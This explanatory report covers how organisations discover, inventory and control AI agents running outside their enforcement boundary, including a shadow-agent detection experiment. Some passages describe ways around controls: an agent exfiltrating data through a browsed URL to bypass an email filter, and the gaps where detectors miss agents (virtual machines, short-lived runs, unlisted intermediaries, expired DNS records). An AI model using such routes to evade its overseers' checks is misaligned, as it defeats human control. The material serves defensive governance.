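# Governing AI agents that run outside a platform's enforcement boundary

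## What an enforcement boundary is and how agents come to run outside it

An AI agent is software in which a language model reads a request and picks an action, such as a database query or a command to the operating system. A tool carries out the action and returns the result to the model, which then picks the next action. Companies use agents to write code, sort support tickets and update records. Many run them on a platform, which is a system for building, hosting or managing agents, such as a cloud service or an office suite. Agent 365, a Microsoft product for managing agents, went on general sale in May 2026. By November, organisations had registered more than 50 million agents in it, according to Microsoft (2026).

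An administrator can usually block or delete an agent that the platform hosts. Other agents run on laptops, in rival companies' clouds or on private computers, where the administrator may be able to discover an agent but not stop it. Whether anyone can restrain such an agent then depends on the owner of the device, the provider of the model, or the operators of the services the agent uses.

### Agents, operators and enforcement points

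Definitions of an agent differ in how much independence they require. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) considers a system more of an agent the more it acts directly in the world, towards long-term goals and with little human direction. By this definition, a language model that plans and books a holiday is more of an agent than an image classifier. *Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) instead uses three conditions, which are more helpful for deciding whether a given program on a laptop is an agent. The software must reach a language model, over the internet or on the same machine; run a loop that turns the model's output into actions; and have tools that act on its surroundings, such as a command shell, the file system or a browser. A commercial coding assistant meets these conditions, and so does a home-made script of a few dozen lines with no installer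 or publisher's signature.

The operator of an agent is the person or organisation that runs it and could switch it off. Chan and colleagues use the narrower terms "user", for whoever gives the agent instructions, and "deployer", for whoever runs the system and serves it to users. An employee who downloads an agent and starts it on her own machine is both user and operator. A deployer may still be involved, because the agent often calls a language model that a company serves over the internet. That company can see the model's inputs and outputs.

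Chan and colleagues define visibility as information about where, why, how and by whom agents are used. Control is the ability to prevent, limit or end an agent's actions, whether or not its operator agrees. If an employee uninstalls an agent at her employer's request, the employer has control only if it could have removed the agent against her wishes. Chan and colleagues argue for more visibility but say it is "not by itself sufficient", since people whom an agent harms may understand exactly what it did and still lack the power to intervene. Kolt (2025), who studies agents through the law and economics of delegation in *Governing AI Agents*, also treats monitoring and enforcement as separate remedies and doubts that either works well on software that makes uninterpretable decisions at great speed and scale.

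Control requires an enforcement point, a place that an action must pass through and where a person or program can refuse it. Login pages, payment services and company firewalls can all be enforcement points. *Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) describes a purpose-built external checkpoint between an agent's decision and its execution, which every consequential action must pass before it takes effect.

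A checkpoint fails when an agent can get the same result by another route. *The Two Boundaries* (McCann, 2026) describes an agent with three tools, for sending email, querying a database and browsing the web. Its owner has installed a filter that searches outgoing email for sensitive information. The agent queries the database, encodes the answer in a web address and opens that address with the browsing tool, so the data leaves without passing through the filter. McCann distinguishes what a system can do from what its governance covers, and calls the uncovered part the region of risk.

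McCann argues that adding filters shrinks that region but cannot eliminate it, because of Rice's theorem (1953). The theorem establishes that no algorithm can decide, for every possible program, whether the program's behaviour has a given non-trivial property, and complying with the policy is such a property. McCann proposes that, instead of acting directly, programs only submit structured requests, which a single boundary performs or denies. The boundary can check the request itself, for example for the required permission, without predicting what the program will do. This is a sound way to build a platform, but it does not help with an agent on somebody else's computer, where the operator decides whether to adopt the architecture.

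An enforcement boundary separates the agents and actions that a given party can technically block, alter or stop from those it cannot. Written rules do not change what falls inside it. For example, if a company forbids its staff to run agents on their home computers, those agents remain outside its boundary until the company has a technical means of blocking their actions.

### Four abilities that come apart

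"Governing" an agent can mean knowing that it exists, seeing what it does, knowing who answers for it, or being able to stop it. A party can have one of these abilities without the others.

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) told organisations in September 2026, "You cannot manage what you do not know", in guidance reported by ITPro in an article of the same name. An organisation cannot make a deliberate decision about a particular agent without knowing that it exists. But a list of agents may record little more than their existence. Agent 365 can import agents from other companies' clouds, and Pozin and Baroudi (2026) note in *What's New in Agent 365* that the details available on each agent depend on where it came from and how its makers built it, so some entries are incomplete.

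How much of an agent's activity an observer can see depends on the observer's role. Chan and colleagues point out that a deployer generally has access to all of an agent's outputs. A bank or a flight-booking site sees only the requests that reach it, so the bank could have a perfect record of an agent's payments without knowing that software made them.

A full record of actions can also point to the wrong party. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), co-written with five other agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and Britain, describes a hypothetical company that gives a procurement agent broad access to its finances, email and contracts. An attacker compromises a minor tool that the agent uses, inherits the agent's privileges, alters contracts and approves payments. The logs record all of this under the trusted agent's identity,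 so they look legitimate, which delays discovery. An agent can also be visible to everyone while nobody is responsible for it. Microsoft's instructions for administrators include a procedure for assigning a new owner to such an agent.

The same instructions show that blocking an agent can stop it only partially. When an administrator blocks an agent made in Copilot Studio, one of Microsoft's tools for building agents, the agent becomes unavailable in Microsoft 365 Copilot and other products such as Outlook and Teams. When the agent comes from SharePoint or Microsoft Foundry, the block affects only its availability in Copilot Chat. An agent may also have started other agents to do parts of its work, and stopping it could mean stopping those as well. Chan and colleagues wrote in 2024 that methods for telling when an agent has created a sub-agent were lacking.

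Stopping an agent does not always require the other three abilities. If a company cuts a network off from the internet, it stops every agent there that depends on a remote model, including agents it didn't know about, but it also stops a good deal of legitimate work.

The distinction affects how to interpret survey results. The Cloud Security Alliance's *The Shadow AI Agent Problem in Enterprise Environments* (2026) reports that 68% of organisations claim high visibility into their agents, and that 65% had a security incident involving an agent in the past year. The Alliance, which ran the survey with the security company Token Security, takes the incidents as evidence against the claimed visibility. That may be right, but the two percentages are not enough to tell whether organisations failed to see the incidents or saw them and could not prevent them.

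### Shadow IT, and what agents add to it

Employees used technology without their IT department's approval long before agents existed, a practice known as shadow IT. The NCSC's 2023 guidance, *Shadow IT*, defines it as the unknown assets that people use within an organisation for business purposes, such as a personal cloud account that holds company files, an unapproved messaging service, or a wireless access point plugged in for better coverage. People usually use these because the approved tools lack a function they need or because requesting new ones is slow, and rarely out of malice. The NCSC separates shadow IT from schemes that let staff work on their own devices, because a working scheme gives the organisation some control over its data and over what the device can reach. With shadow IT, the organisation cannot tell whether the risk is negligible or critical.

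AI tools have spread in the same way. In Microsoft research cited by the NCSC, 71% of UK employees said they had used AI tools that their employer had not approved (Infosecurity Magazine, *NCSC Warns Shadow AI Creates New Security Risks*). In a 2025 survey of 48,000 people worldwide, cited by Canale and Soulis, 44% admitted using AI in ways that broke their organisation's policies and 61% had avoided revealing their use. These figures cover all AI tools, including chatbots, so they show how readily staff bypass the rules but not how many run shadow agents, which are agents that their organisation has not approved.

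Agents differ from earlier shadow IT in what they can do once installed. An employee who pastes text into an unapproved chatbot discloses that text, but an agent she starts on her laptop runs with her rights, so it can open the files she can open, change the records she can change, and run commands as if she had typed them. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners say that an agent's privileges directly determine how much risk it can introduce, and this agent has all of the employee's privileges. An attacker who takes over the agent gains those privileges too.

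Agents can also make further tools. An agent may write a script and schedule it to run every night, install software packages, or set up an MCP server, a program that offers tools or data to agents through a common standard, the Model Context Protocol. Nobody has approved these additions, and some of them may call a language model and take actions themselves. Canale and Soulis cite a security vendor's finding that 50.8% of nearly 10,000 developers' machines had at least one MCP server. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) calls the creation of new tools only an emerging concern, because most agents that enterprises have deployed cannot run code without restriction. That reason applies less to agents that employees install themselves, since many of those are coding agents, which are designed to run code. Nobody has measured how often unapproved tools create others.

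### One analyst, three agents

Consider an analyst who uses an agent to update her employer's customer records. She might do so in any of three ways.

She could build the agent on her employer's platform. Microsoft's platform, for example, gives each agent its own identity, separate from any employee's, and lets administrators monitor the agent's activity and enforce policies on it. We call this the platform agent.

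She could instead install an agent on her work laptop and run it under her own login, using a commercial model over the internet. Pozin and Baroudi write that such agents can read files, execute code and act on a user's behalf "without touching managed cloud services". The laptop agent changes the customer records through her account, so the database records the changes as hers.

Or she could run the agent at home on her own computer, using an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download and run without the developer's involvement. The model runs on the same computer, so requests to it do not cross a network. Her employer's software is not installed there.

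| Agent | Who can see it | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Platform agent | The analyst, her employer and the platform's provider | All three |
| Laptop agent | The analyst; her employer, if it detects the program; the model's provider, which sees the requests to the model | The analyst; her employer, as far as its device policies reach; the model's provider, by refusing requests |
| Home agent | The analyst. Her employer sees only changes to its records, under her login | The analyst. Her employer can close her access to the records, which ends the updates and leaves the agent running |

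The employer has only partial control over the laptop agent. Microsoft announced in May 2026 that customers in an early-access programme could find OpenClaw, a personal agent that people install on their own devices, on company computers running Windows. They could also "block common ways that OpenClaw runs", which may not stop the others. *Microsoft Ignite 2026* (Burgerhout, 2026) summarises a different response that Microsoft had in preview by November, in which a managed device with an unapproved agent on it counts as noncompliant and loses access to company data. The agent itself is unaffected, but the employer controls the enforcement point at the data. The model's provider can also cut the analyst off, though according to Canale and Soulis most agents let their user switch to another route to a model by changing a single setting.

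The employer's control over the home agent depends on where the records are. While they are in the company's database, the agent has to log in, and the company can refuse it access. If the analyst has copied them to her own computer, the agent can do anything with the copy, and only the person who started the agent can stop it.

### Whose boundary

The home agent runs outside the employer's enforcement boundary, but its attempts to change the company's database fall within it. The phrase "outside the enforcement boundary" is therefore incomplete unless the writer specifies whose boundary and which actions.

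Agents in rival clouds show the same thing at the scale of large companies. Agent 365 can connect to a customer's accounts with Amazon and Google and list the agents there. According to Microsoft's documentation, an administrator using Microsoft's console can then take only the actions that the other platform's programming interface supports. Pozin and Baroudi name deletion as the starting point, where the other platform allows it. Microsoft's list can therefore show an agent on Amazon's cloud in full, but an administrator can control it from Microsoft's console only as far as Amazon permits. Amazon can stop the agent at any time, and so can the customer by signing in to its Amazon account.

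Agents end up outside a party's boundary through ordinary business as well as disobedience. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes three settings in which an organisation might use agents: an internal pipeline, such as one for insurance claims, where it controls every agent and can set the rules alone; a marketplace shared with other organisations under common rules; and the open internet, where its agents rely on infrastructure it does not control. Even if the organisation has approved all its own agents, it has no power over the other agents they meet.

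Some operators will choose such an arrangement because it is hard to police. Chan and colleagues expect that a malicious actor could run a downloaded agent on private hardware to avoid regulators' notice, and they look for enforcement points among the other parties the agent needs. A cloud company could require customers who run agents at large scale to prove that certain safeguards are in place. A bank could refuse requests from any agent that lacks an identifier from a trusted source. Neither measure covers every agent, since a small agent on a home computer rents no cloud servers, and a bank may never detect an agent that operates a website by clicking and typing as a person would.

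## Finding agents that nobody registered

Discovery means searching for agents through the traces they leave, without relying on anyone to declare them. An organisation could ask its managers, but their answers would be hard to check. *From Frontier to Shadow AI* (2026) reports interviews with 32 people in executive, management and other leadership roles at 27 organisations. Most described unapproved AI as common, and one put its use at "close to 80 or 90% of people". Yet several denied that their staff were running unapproved agents, and described the AI use they knew of as casual chat. The interviews don't establish whether the agents were absent or unnoticed, because a manager who had never looked for agents could honestly give the same answer.

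Agents leave traces on the device they run on, on the network, in the records of online services that grant them access, and in the cloud accounts that host them. An agent rarely leaves traces in all four, and a home-made one may leave very few.

### The device

A detection program on a laptop can read the list of running processes, records of installed software and the configuration files in each user's folders. Canale and Soulis sort this evidence into six layers: the identity of the software, such as its install path and its publisher's signature; the structure of the running process, including any other processes it has started; its network connections; installation records; configuration; and Windows' record of programs that have run.

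Commercial agents are fairly easy to recognise from this evidence. On Canale and Soulis's test workstation, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, left traces in all six layers. A short Python script that imitated an agent left traces in only two. It had a connection to Anthropic's servers and had started a command shell, a program that runs text commands. After such a script stops, Windows may still have a record that Python ran, but any other Python program would leave the same record.

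Defender for Endpoint, Microsoft's security product for laptops and other devices, searches for known agent products. Microsoft says it covers more than 20 local agents, including Claude Code, ChatGPT Desktop, Cursor and OpenClaw. It also reads some of an agent's settings, such as which MCP servers the agent connects to and whether it may act without asking its user for approval. A security team can combine these settings with the user's permissions to estimate, before the agent has done anything, what it could reach. Directions on Microsoft (2026), an analyst firm, noted in June that the features were still in preview and would require one of the product's higher licences. They work only on devices that the organisation has enrolled.

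The number of entries in such a list can differ from the number of running agents. Microsoft counts each combination of user, device and agent type as one agent, so if one person runs Claude Code in 15 project folders on the same laptop, the list shows one entry.

Traces of a product do not prove that anybody uses it. Canale and Soulis ran their detector with administrator rights and found background services from two desktop agents. These services run whether or not anyone opens the application. An earlier version of the detector also reported the remains of a GitHub Copilot command-line agent that nobody had installed, because a different Copilot program, built into a code editor, had started using the same configuration folder.

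Device evidence does not cover agents that run entirely in the cloud or on computers the organisation does not manage. It also usually misses agents inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer whose processes the host does not list.

### The network

A company's firewall or web proxy logs the connections that pass through it. Another Microsoft product, Defender for Cloud Apps, compares these logs with a catalog of more than 31,000 cloud applications. Microsoft states that by default the product cannot discover an application outside the catalog, although an administrator can add a custom entry. When the product cannot match part of a web address to the catalog, it tags that part as "Other".

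A match is good evidence that somebody on the network used a service, but it does not show which program did. If an approved application and an unapproved script call the same model provider, their log entries look alike. The logs also omit requests to models that run on the agent's own machine, and traffic from laptops that connect from elsewhere without the company's proxy software.

Encryption hides the content of a connection but not the size, direction and timing of the packets. A language model usually sends its answer in small pieces as it produces them, which gives the traffic a recognisable rhythm. *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis* (2025) describes a neural network trained to identify agents from this metadata alone. The researchers wrote prompts to exercise the functions of various agents and recorded the resulting traffic as training data. Canale and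 Soulis cite a score of 0.866 for this method, where 1 would mean no missed or mistaken identifications.

In *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026) tried to identify the model instead. They sent 60 prompts to each of ten models, 100 times per prompt, and reduced each session's traffic to 168 statistics about packets and pauses. A classifier trained on these statistics reached 97.7% balanced accuracy (the share of each model's sessions it identified correctly, averaged over the ten models), compared with 10% for guessing.

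This result is of limited use for discovery. Every session in the test came from one of the ten models, and the classifier had trained on examples from each, so it learned to tell the models apart. An organisation looking for agents must first separate model traffic from video calls, software updates and everything else on its network. The researchers also assumed that an observer could tell where each interaction began and ended, and they ran the models on their own server. Traffic from a commercial service with many simultaneous customers might look different.

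Unapproved agents are also harder to find because they are rare. If a network carried 100,000 ordinary connections a day and 100 from unapproved agents, a classifier that wrongly flagged just 1% of the ordinary connections would raise 1,000 false alarms a day and at most 100 correct ones.

Traffic analysis is also intrusive. In the same benchmark, Pouryousef and colleagues inferred which of six kinds of prompt a user had sent, such as a coding request or a mathematics problem, with 76.7% mean accuracy. An employer using this method to look for agents could learn a lot about what its staff were asking.

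### Access grants

When an employee connects an application to her work account, she usually sees a list of permissions and approves it. Many services handle this through OAuth 2.0, a standard for giving an application limited access to an account without sharing the user's password. The service records each grant.

In Google Workspace, Google's office suite, an administrator can see which applications have accessed the company's Google data and which ones users have asked to use. Each application's permissions show what data it could read or change. The console sorts applications by whether they belong to Google, the organisation or a third party, so the administrator has to find out separately which ones contain an agent. Details of third-party applications typically appear 24 to 48 hours after authorisation, and an agent could read a lot of mail in that time.

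Grants have an advantage over device and network evidence because they do not depend on where the application runs. A program on a private server needs the same grant as one on a company laptop, and the grant appears in the same list. Grants may be the only evidence an organisation has of agents on hardware it cannot inspect.

The record also contains an exact identifier for each application, which helps after an incident. In April 2026 the web-hosting company Vercel disclosed that attackers had compromised Context.ai, an outside AI tool used by one of its employees. They then took over the employee's Google Workspace account and reached some of Vercel's internal systems. According to Guardz's *Vercel Data Breach Driven by OAuth Compromise*, Vercel published the application's OAuth identifier so that other organisations could search for it. An administrator could look for it in her own list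 without knowing which employee had connected the tool or on which machine, but only because Vercel had already found the problem.

An agent that works through its user's existing login, like the analyst's laptop agent, may not need its own grant. An agent that works only with files on a laptop doesn't appear in any service's grant records.

### Cloud accounts

An organisation that builds agents on a cloud platform can get a list of them from the platform. Once a customer has bought the necessary licence and opted in, Microsoft Defender automatically discovers all the custom agents that the customer's staff have built in Copilot Studio. The inventory can also include agents from Microsoft Foundry and from Amazon's and Google's agent-building services. Defender stores repeated snapshots of each agent, so an investigator can check how its recorded details have changed and may be able to examine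 it even after someone has deleted it.

A platform's own records require the least inference, because the platform created the agents. Many of these agents are "unregistered" only in that nobody told the security team about them. A list drawn from these records can be complete for one customer account on one platform and still omit an agent that an employee builds in a personal account, or in a company account that nobody has connected to the inventory.

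An employee can also rent an ordinary virtual server and run a home-made agent on it. The cloud provider's record of the server may not identify the software as an agent. Usage data may give a clue. For example, if someone uploads an unusual amount of data to a cloud service, Defender for Cloud Apps can identify the resource that received it, but an administrator would still have to find out what was running there.

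### The behavioural-twin argument

Catalogs and product lists work poorly for home-made agents, which have no product name. Security software has long detected unknown malware by looking for suspicious behaviour, such as a word processor starting a command shell. Agents seem to behave distinctively too, since they keep a connection to a remote service and run commands between messages. Canale and Soulis argue, however, that behaviour alone cannot separate agents from ordinary software.

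They divide what an observer can record about a running program *p* into two parts:

x(p) = (β(p), ι(p))

The identity, ι(p), consists of the names of the product, its publisher and the software package, plus the host name or address range of the remote service. The behaviour, β(p), is everything else, including which processes the program starts, which files it changes, and the number, timing and volume of its connections. The names of generic components such as python.exe count as behaviour because they indicate the kind of program running, not the specific product.

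Two programs *a* and *b* are behavioural twins if β(a) = β(b) and ι(a) ≠ ι(b). Any detector *f* that uses only behaviour receives the same input for both programs, so f(a) = f(b). If *a* is an agent and *b* is not, the detector must either miss the agent or raise a false alarm about the other program.

Such a pair is easy to make. The first script repeatedly contacts a language model and passes commands to a shell. The second is the same script with the model's address replaced by that of a package index, a public directory of software libraries. The processes, connections and timing can stay the same, but the second script is ordinary automation.

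Canale and Soulis call their statement trivial, since it follows directly from the definitions. Its practical importance depends on how closely other software resembles an agent, and on a developer's computer the resemblance can be close. Typing "npm install", a standard command for adding JavaScript libraries, starts a program that downloads files over an encrypted connection and runs their installation scripts through a shell. Code editors with built-in terminals do something similar throughout the day.

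The argument does not rule out better behavioural detectors. Exact twins behave identically by definition, but a real agent and a real automation script may differ in ways a detector could measure. For instance, the agent receives its answers as a stream of small pieces and may run its next command just after a stream ends. Both are behaviour in Canale and Soulis's sense, and the traffic studies give some reason to think the streaming pattern is recognisable. Canale and Soulis leave testing richer behavioural detectors on real agents and real automation to future work.

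Identity alone is also not enough, because a chat program and an agent can connect to the same model provider. Canale and Soulis therefore look for a process that both contacts a known model service and acts on the machine. Somebody has to maintain the list of known model services. Their list has 184 entries, plus signatures for 39 tools, and an earlier version lacked an address range that Anthropic had published.

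### The experiment

Canale and Soulis built this method into Agent Detector, an open-source Windows program that notifies users when it finds an unapproved agent but does not block anything. The program starts with the operating system's table of connections, which lists the process and remote address for each connection but not the name of the remote service. It can get the name from recent address lookups stored on the computer, or from ranges of addresses that a provider reserves for its models. It then reports a probable agent if the process has started a shell, directly or through another process. It also reports other evidence, such as MCP servers and models running on the computer.

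The test ran on one laptop and covered 12 synthetic agents, 3 AI components and 9 benign workloads. Most of the synthetic agents contacted a real model provider every five seconds with an invalid key, received a refusal, and sent a harmless command to a shell. Others used a local model, drove a browser or worked intermittently. The components were AI software that did not meet the definition of an agent: a process that loaded a module for running models, an MCP server on its own, and a program that contacted a model but had no tools. The benign workloads were three programs that behaved like the agents, five common developer tasks, and a script that contained a setting for a model service but did not use the service.

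Two behavioural rules serve as a comparison. The interpreter rule flags a program that runs scripts, such as Python or Node.js, if it has started a shell and has an outgoing connection on the standard port for encrypted web traffic. The any-process rule applies the same test to any program. Every workload ran five times with standard user rights, and a detection counts in the table if it occurred in most of those runs. Precision is the share of flagged workloads that were agents, and recall is the share of agents flagged. Both measures exclude the components.

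| Detector | Agents flagged, of 12 | Benign workloads flagged, of 9 | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpreter rule | 9 | 4 | 0.69 | 0.75 |
| Any-process rule | 10 | 4 | 0.71 | 0.83 |
| Agent Detector | 12 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Both rules flagged all three twins, as expected, and also "npm install". Both missed the agent with a local model and the one that drove a browser. Agent Detector found all three AI components, while each rule found only the MCP server. A detector that searched for the file names of known products found the real tools on the laptop but none of the synthetic agents, which had no product names by design. In five more runs with administrator rights, Agent Detector found 11 of the 12 agents (a recall of 0.92) and again flagged nothing benign.

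Canale and Soulis say the perfect scores overstate Agent Detector's performance more than any other figures in the paper. Two of the 12 agents appeared in only three of the five runs. They had also corrected the program after seeing it fail on some of the same workloads. An early version flagged the benign script with the unused setting, and a later one missed all four agents whose providers sit behind a content-delivery network, a set of servers that many unrelated websites share. Those five cases show that the corrections work, but they are no longer an independent test. Every scan also ran within seconds of the agent's start, when the evidence was fresh, whereas in normal use the program scans once an hour.

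The definition of success was also generous. For the intermittent agent, Agent Detector reported only that a process was communicating with a model, the same finding it gave for the program with no tools. For the browser-driving agent, it also recorded the automated browser but did not report a probable agent, because that finding requires a shell. If only reports of a probable agent counted, the detector would have found 10 of the 12 agents, the same number as the any-process rule. The detector's only advantage on this bench would then be that it raised no false alarms.

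That advantage depends on the mix of workloads. Without the three twins, the interpreter rule would have had nine correct detections and one false alarm, for a precision of 0.90 instead of 0.69. The paper acknowledges that precision on its bench depends on the number of twins included, and that with so few workloads the detectors' confidence intervals overlap. The 95% interval for precision is 0.74 to 1.00 for Agent Detector and 0.39 to 0.91 for the interpreter rule. The set-up favoured the rules in one respect, because they checked the laptop about once a second while Agent Detector scanned three times per workload.

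The experiment supports the twin argument well, because the twins produced exactly the errors the argument predicts. But it gives little idea of how often Agent Detector would be right across a company's laptops.

### How long the evidence lasts

Two further experiments measured detection when scans were not timed to catch an agent's activity. In one, a synthetic agent contacted Anthropic's servers every ten seconds, starting a brief shell for each call and closing the connection five seconds after it. Canale and Soulis scanned the laptop 40 times at random intervals over about seven minutes. Agent Detector reported the agent in 15 scans, or 38%. Only 4 scans found the connection and a shell together, the evidence needed to call it a probable agent.

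The chance of finding an agent during a day depends on how long it works. If each hourly scan independently had a 38% chance of finding an active agent, eight scans over a working day would have about a 98% chance of finding one that was active throughout. An agent that worked for ten minutes a day would have a one-in-six chance of being active during a scan, so the chance of finding it that day would be about 6%. Real agents may keep connections open for more or less of the time than this synthetic one, and nobody has measured that in real work sessions.

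The other experiment concerned Domain Name System (DNS) records, which link a service's name to its numerical address. Before a program contacts a service, the computer looks up the address and stores the answer for a limited time. Agent Detector needs that stored answer when a provider uses a content-delivery network, because many websites can share one address.

Canale and Soulis ran one agent for each of four such providers: OpenAI, Mistral, Groq and OpenRouter, which resells access to many models. In each of three runs, every agent kept a single connection open for six minutes while Agent Detector scanned every 15 seconds. The detector attributed the connection to the right provider in 168 of 288 scans. All the agents stayed connected to the end, but no attribution succeeded after 295 seconds, because the stored answers had expired. OpenAI's answers last at most 60 seconds, and in one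 run the detector never attributed that agent's connection. When the agents instead closed their connections after each call, new connections required new lookups, and attribution succeeded in 25 of the 31 scans that found an agent connected.

An hourly scan will therefore usually fail to identify an agent that keeps one connection open to such a provider. Anthropic avoids this problem by publishing an address range that is reserved for its API and does not expire. Other providers could do the same, which would make agents easier to discover without cooperation from the people who run the agents.

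### Agents that the detector missed

Besides the 12 agents in the table, Canale and Soulis tested Agent Detector on three cases that they expected to be difficult. It missed an agent that reached its model through an intermediary absent from the catalog, one that ran for five seconds and finished before the scan, and one inside Windows Subsystem for Linux 2, which runs Linux programs in a virtual machine. The program's scope also excludes cloud agents, personal devices and deliberate evasion by a user with administrator rights.

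These gaps need different remedies. Software that records events continuously could catch a short-lived agent, since it would log both the lookup of a model provider's address and the shell that started afterwards. Such software exists but was not tested in the study, and it would produce far more data than an hourly scan. Continuous recording on the laptop would not help with an unlisted intermediary, because the missing information is the identity of the service. Finding agents in virtual machines or in the cloud requires evidence from those systems.

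In a test on the real AI tools on a laptop, Agent Detector also agreed with a separate inventory script on all nine tools checked, including one that was absent. This is reassuring about well-known products, but the script read the same kinds of records as the detector, so both could have missed the same things.

### Agents in public code

*Agentic Much?* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger academic search, which looked for agents through what they produce. It covered 128,018 software projects on GitHub, a site where developers store and share code. The researchers looked for instruction files written for agents, agents credited as authors of changes, and names and labels that agents give to their work, compiling 196 such signs for 63 coding agents and tools. In February 2026 they estimated that between 22.20% and 28.66% of the projects used coding agents.

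The signs were rarely wrong. Two researchers checked about 400 flagged files, 399 flagged changes and 399 flagged pull requests, which are proposals to merge changes into a project. They found no files, eight changes and one pull request that had clearly been flagged by mistake, along with some borderline cases.

A follow-up study, *Agentic Very Much!* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026), found signs of agents in 71.83% of 12,794 projects created after the end of August 2025, compared with 26.46% of the older projects in a repeat of the analysis. The newer projects all had at least 100 changes, 5,000 lines of code and 10 stars, which GitHub users give to projects that interest them. Robbes, Matricon and colleagues note that these thresholds may favour projects with agents, since agents produce a lot of code quickly.

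They also tried to estimate how many projects they had missed. Among newer projects with an agent's configuration files, or a setting that excludes such files from the shared code, 73.23% also had changes credited to an agent. The rest presumably used agents without crediting them. Among the 5,114 projects without any sign of such files, 1,510 had credited changes. If agent users in this group credited their agents at the same rate, about 1,510 ÷ 0.7323, or 2,062, of these projects used agents. That raises the overall estimate from 71.83% to 76.15%. The estimate is too low if developers who leave no sign of configuration files are also less likely to credit their agents.

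There is some evidence that agents write code without being credited. The median change that Robbes and colleagues classified as human work added 10 lines of code in the older projects and 29 in the newer ones. They consider so large an increase in human output implausible and suspect that agents wrote many of these changes, but they present this as a hypothesis that needs further study. The newer projects also differ in programming language and subject, which might account for part of the increase.

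The GitHub studies cover public code, not company laptops, and the signs they use to detect agents don't show whether an employer approved them. But they show, on a far larger scale than the experiment with synthetic agents, that verifying detected agents is easier than counting missed ones. Robbes and colleagues could check the changes they flagged by hand, but had to infer the undetected ones from a ratio and an odd increase in the size of changes. Canale and Soulis could calculate recall because they had started every agent themselves. They propose informing and consulting the workforce, then running Agent Detector silently on a group of employees' laptops for a few weeks to measure how common shadow agents are and how often the program raises false alarms. They would need a second source of evidence on the same laptops to learn how many agents it missed.

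## Inventories and registries of agents

An organisation that finds or builds an agent needs to record its purpose and who is responsible for it. An inventory is the organisation's own list of the agents it has found or been told about. A registry is a maintained list with set rules for admitting agents. Other people or systems consult it, for example to decide which agents staff may install. Some products combine the two.

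Neither an inventory nor a registry can stop an agent by itself. A "Delete" button beside an entry works only if the system that hosts the agent accepts the command.

### What a record holds

If the analyst's agent alters 4,000 customer records overnight, her employer needs to know who owns the agent, because the owner can explain the changes or switch it off. A statement of the agent's purpose would help establish whether it malfunctioned or did the job the analyst gave it. The employer also needs to know what else the agent had permission to change and whether it is still running. The name of its model would show which provider, if any, might have a log of its requests.

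According to Pozin and Baroudi, Microsoft's Agent 365 has fields for an agent's name, description, publisher, platform, owner, availability, permissions, data sources, tools, certifications and usage. A map view shows the agent's connections to other agents, which could help an employer work out whether an agent's mistake started somewhere else.

The permissions and usage fields are more reliable than the purpose field, because the platform grants the permissions and runs the agent, so it can fill them in automatically. The purpose is usually a description that somebody typed in. If the owner of an agent that summarises support tickets later lets it issue refunds, the platform can update the list of permissions, but the description may still mention only summaries. An auditor who searched the descriptions for agents that handle money would miss this agent.

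### How records arise and go out of date

Builders declare some agents to a registry. An administrator can add others by copying records from another platform's list (synchronisation), and security software can discover agents missing from both. All three kinds of record go out of date, for different reasons.

Some platforms register an agent when it is built. According to Microsoft's *Connect existing agents*, agents built with Microsoft Foundry, Copilot Studio or Agent Builder, a tool inside Microsoft 365 Copilot, enter Agent 365 automatically. Developers who build agents outside Microsoft's products have to connect them. An agent that is never connected is missing from the Agent 365 list unless someone finds it another way.

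A declared record also lasts only as long as the registry that holds it. On 1 May 2026, Microsoft's *Agent Registry API transition to Agent 365* (2026) gave customers about six weeks to re-register agents they had entered through an older programming interface. Microsoft warned that agents not re-registered would "stop functioning", but also said the change would not affect agents' behaviour. The two statements could both be true if these agents would stop working only within Microsoft 365. An agent on a developer's own server could presumably keep running without a record.

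Synchronised records are only as recent as the last synchronisation. To copy a list from Amazon's cloud, an administrator enters an access key, chooses a region and presses a button. Microsoft wrote in its instructions for the preview version that scheduled synchronisation would come in a later release. If the administrator synchronises on Monday and a developer builds an agent on Tuesday, the agent will be missing from the copied list until somebody synchronises again.

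The connection can also fail, for instance if someone replaces the access key in Amazon's console and forgets to update it in Microsoft's. Agent 365 shows the date and result of the last synchronisation, so an administrator can tell how old the copy is. In November Microsoft announced a way to connect some platforms without stored keys, which would remove this cause of failure.

A record created by discovering an agent contains only what can be learned from the agent's traces. Microsoft (2026) describes the entries on a page called Shadow AI, where administrators can look for unapproved agents. Each entry lists the dates the agent was first used, last used and last detected by a scan, and the number of devices and users. If the company also uses a Microsoft product that routes its network traffic, the entry includes how many sites the agent contacted and how much data it sent and received.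 These fields give some idea of the scale of use, but they do not include the agent's purpose or a person responsible for it.

If an agent's record shows that a scan last detected it three weeks ago, the employee may have removed it. But the agent may still be in daily use if an update changed its name or location so that the scanner no longer recognises it.

### When the owner leaves

The owner listed for an agent goes out of date when that person changes jobs. Some agents work through their owner's access and should lose it when the company closes the owner's account. They are likely to fail soon after the owner leaves, and someone will probably notice. Other agents have their own credentials and can keep working, so one might update a database every night for years without anyone remembering why. Agent 365 supports both arrangements.

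Administrators can assign an agent a new owner in Agent 365, but Microsoft supports this only for shared agents made in Agent Builder or Copilot Studio. The new owner can edit or delete the agent and open any files that the previous owner uploaded, while the previous owner loses all access. Those files may be sensitive. For example, if a personnel manager built an agent to answer questions about pay, the new owner could open the documents she gave it.

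Pozin and Baroudi also describe a rule that automatically reassigns ownerless agents, starting with those made in Agent Builder. The rule ensures that someone can change or delete a reassigned agent, but not that the new owner knows what it does or which teams rely on it. A registry could therefore list an owner for every agent even if many of those owners have never looked at their agents.

Some agents outlast the project they were built for. *Microsoft offers free clean-up for inactive Agent IDs* (Bradley, 2026) describes a policy in Entra, Microsoft's identity service, that notifies the owners of inactive agents and disables the agents' identities. An administrator can exempt seasonal agents, such as one that helps prepare annual accounts. However, an agent that still runs every night counts as active under this policy, even if its owner left two years ago and nobody reads its output.

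### What an administrator can do with each record

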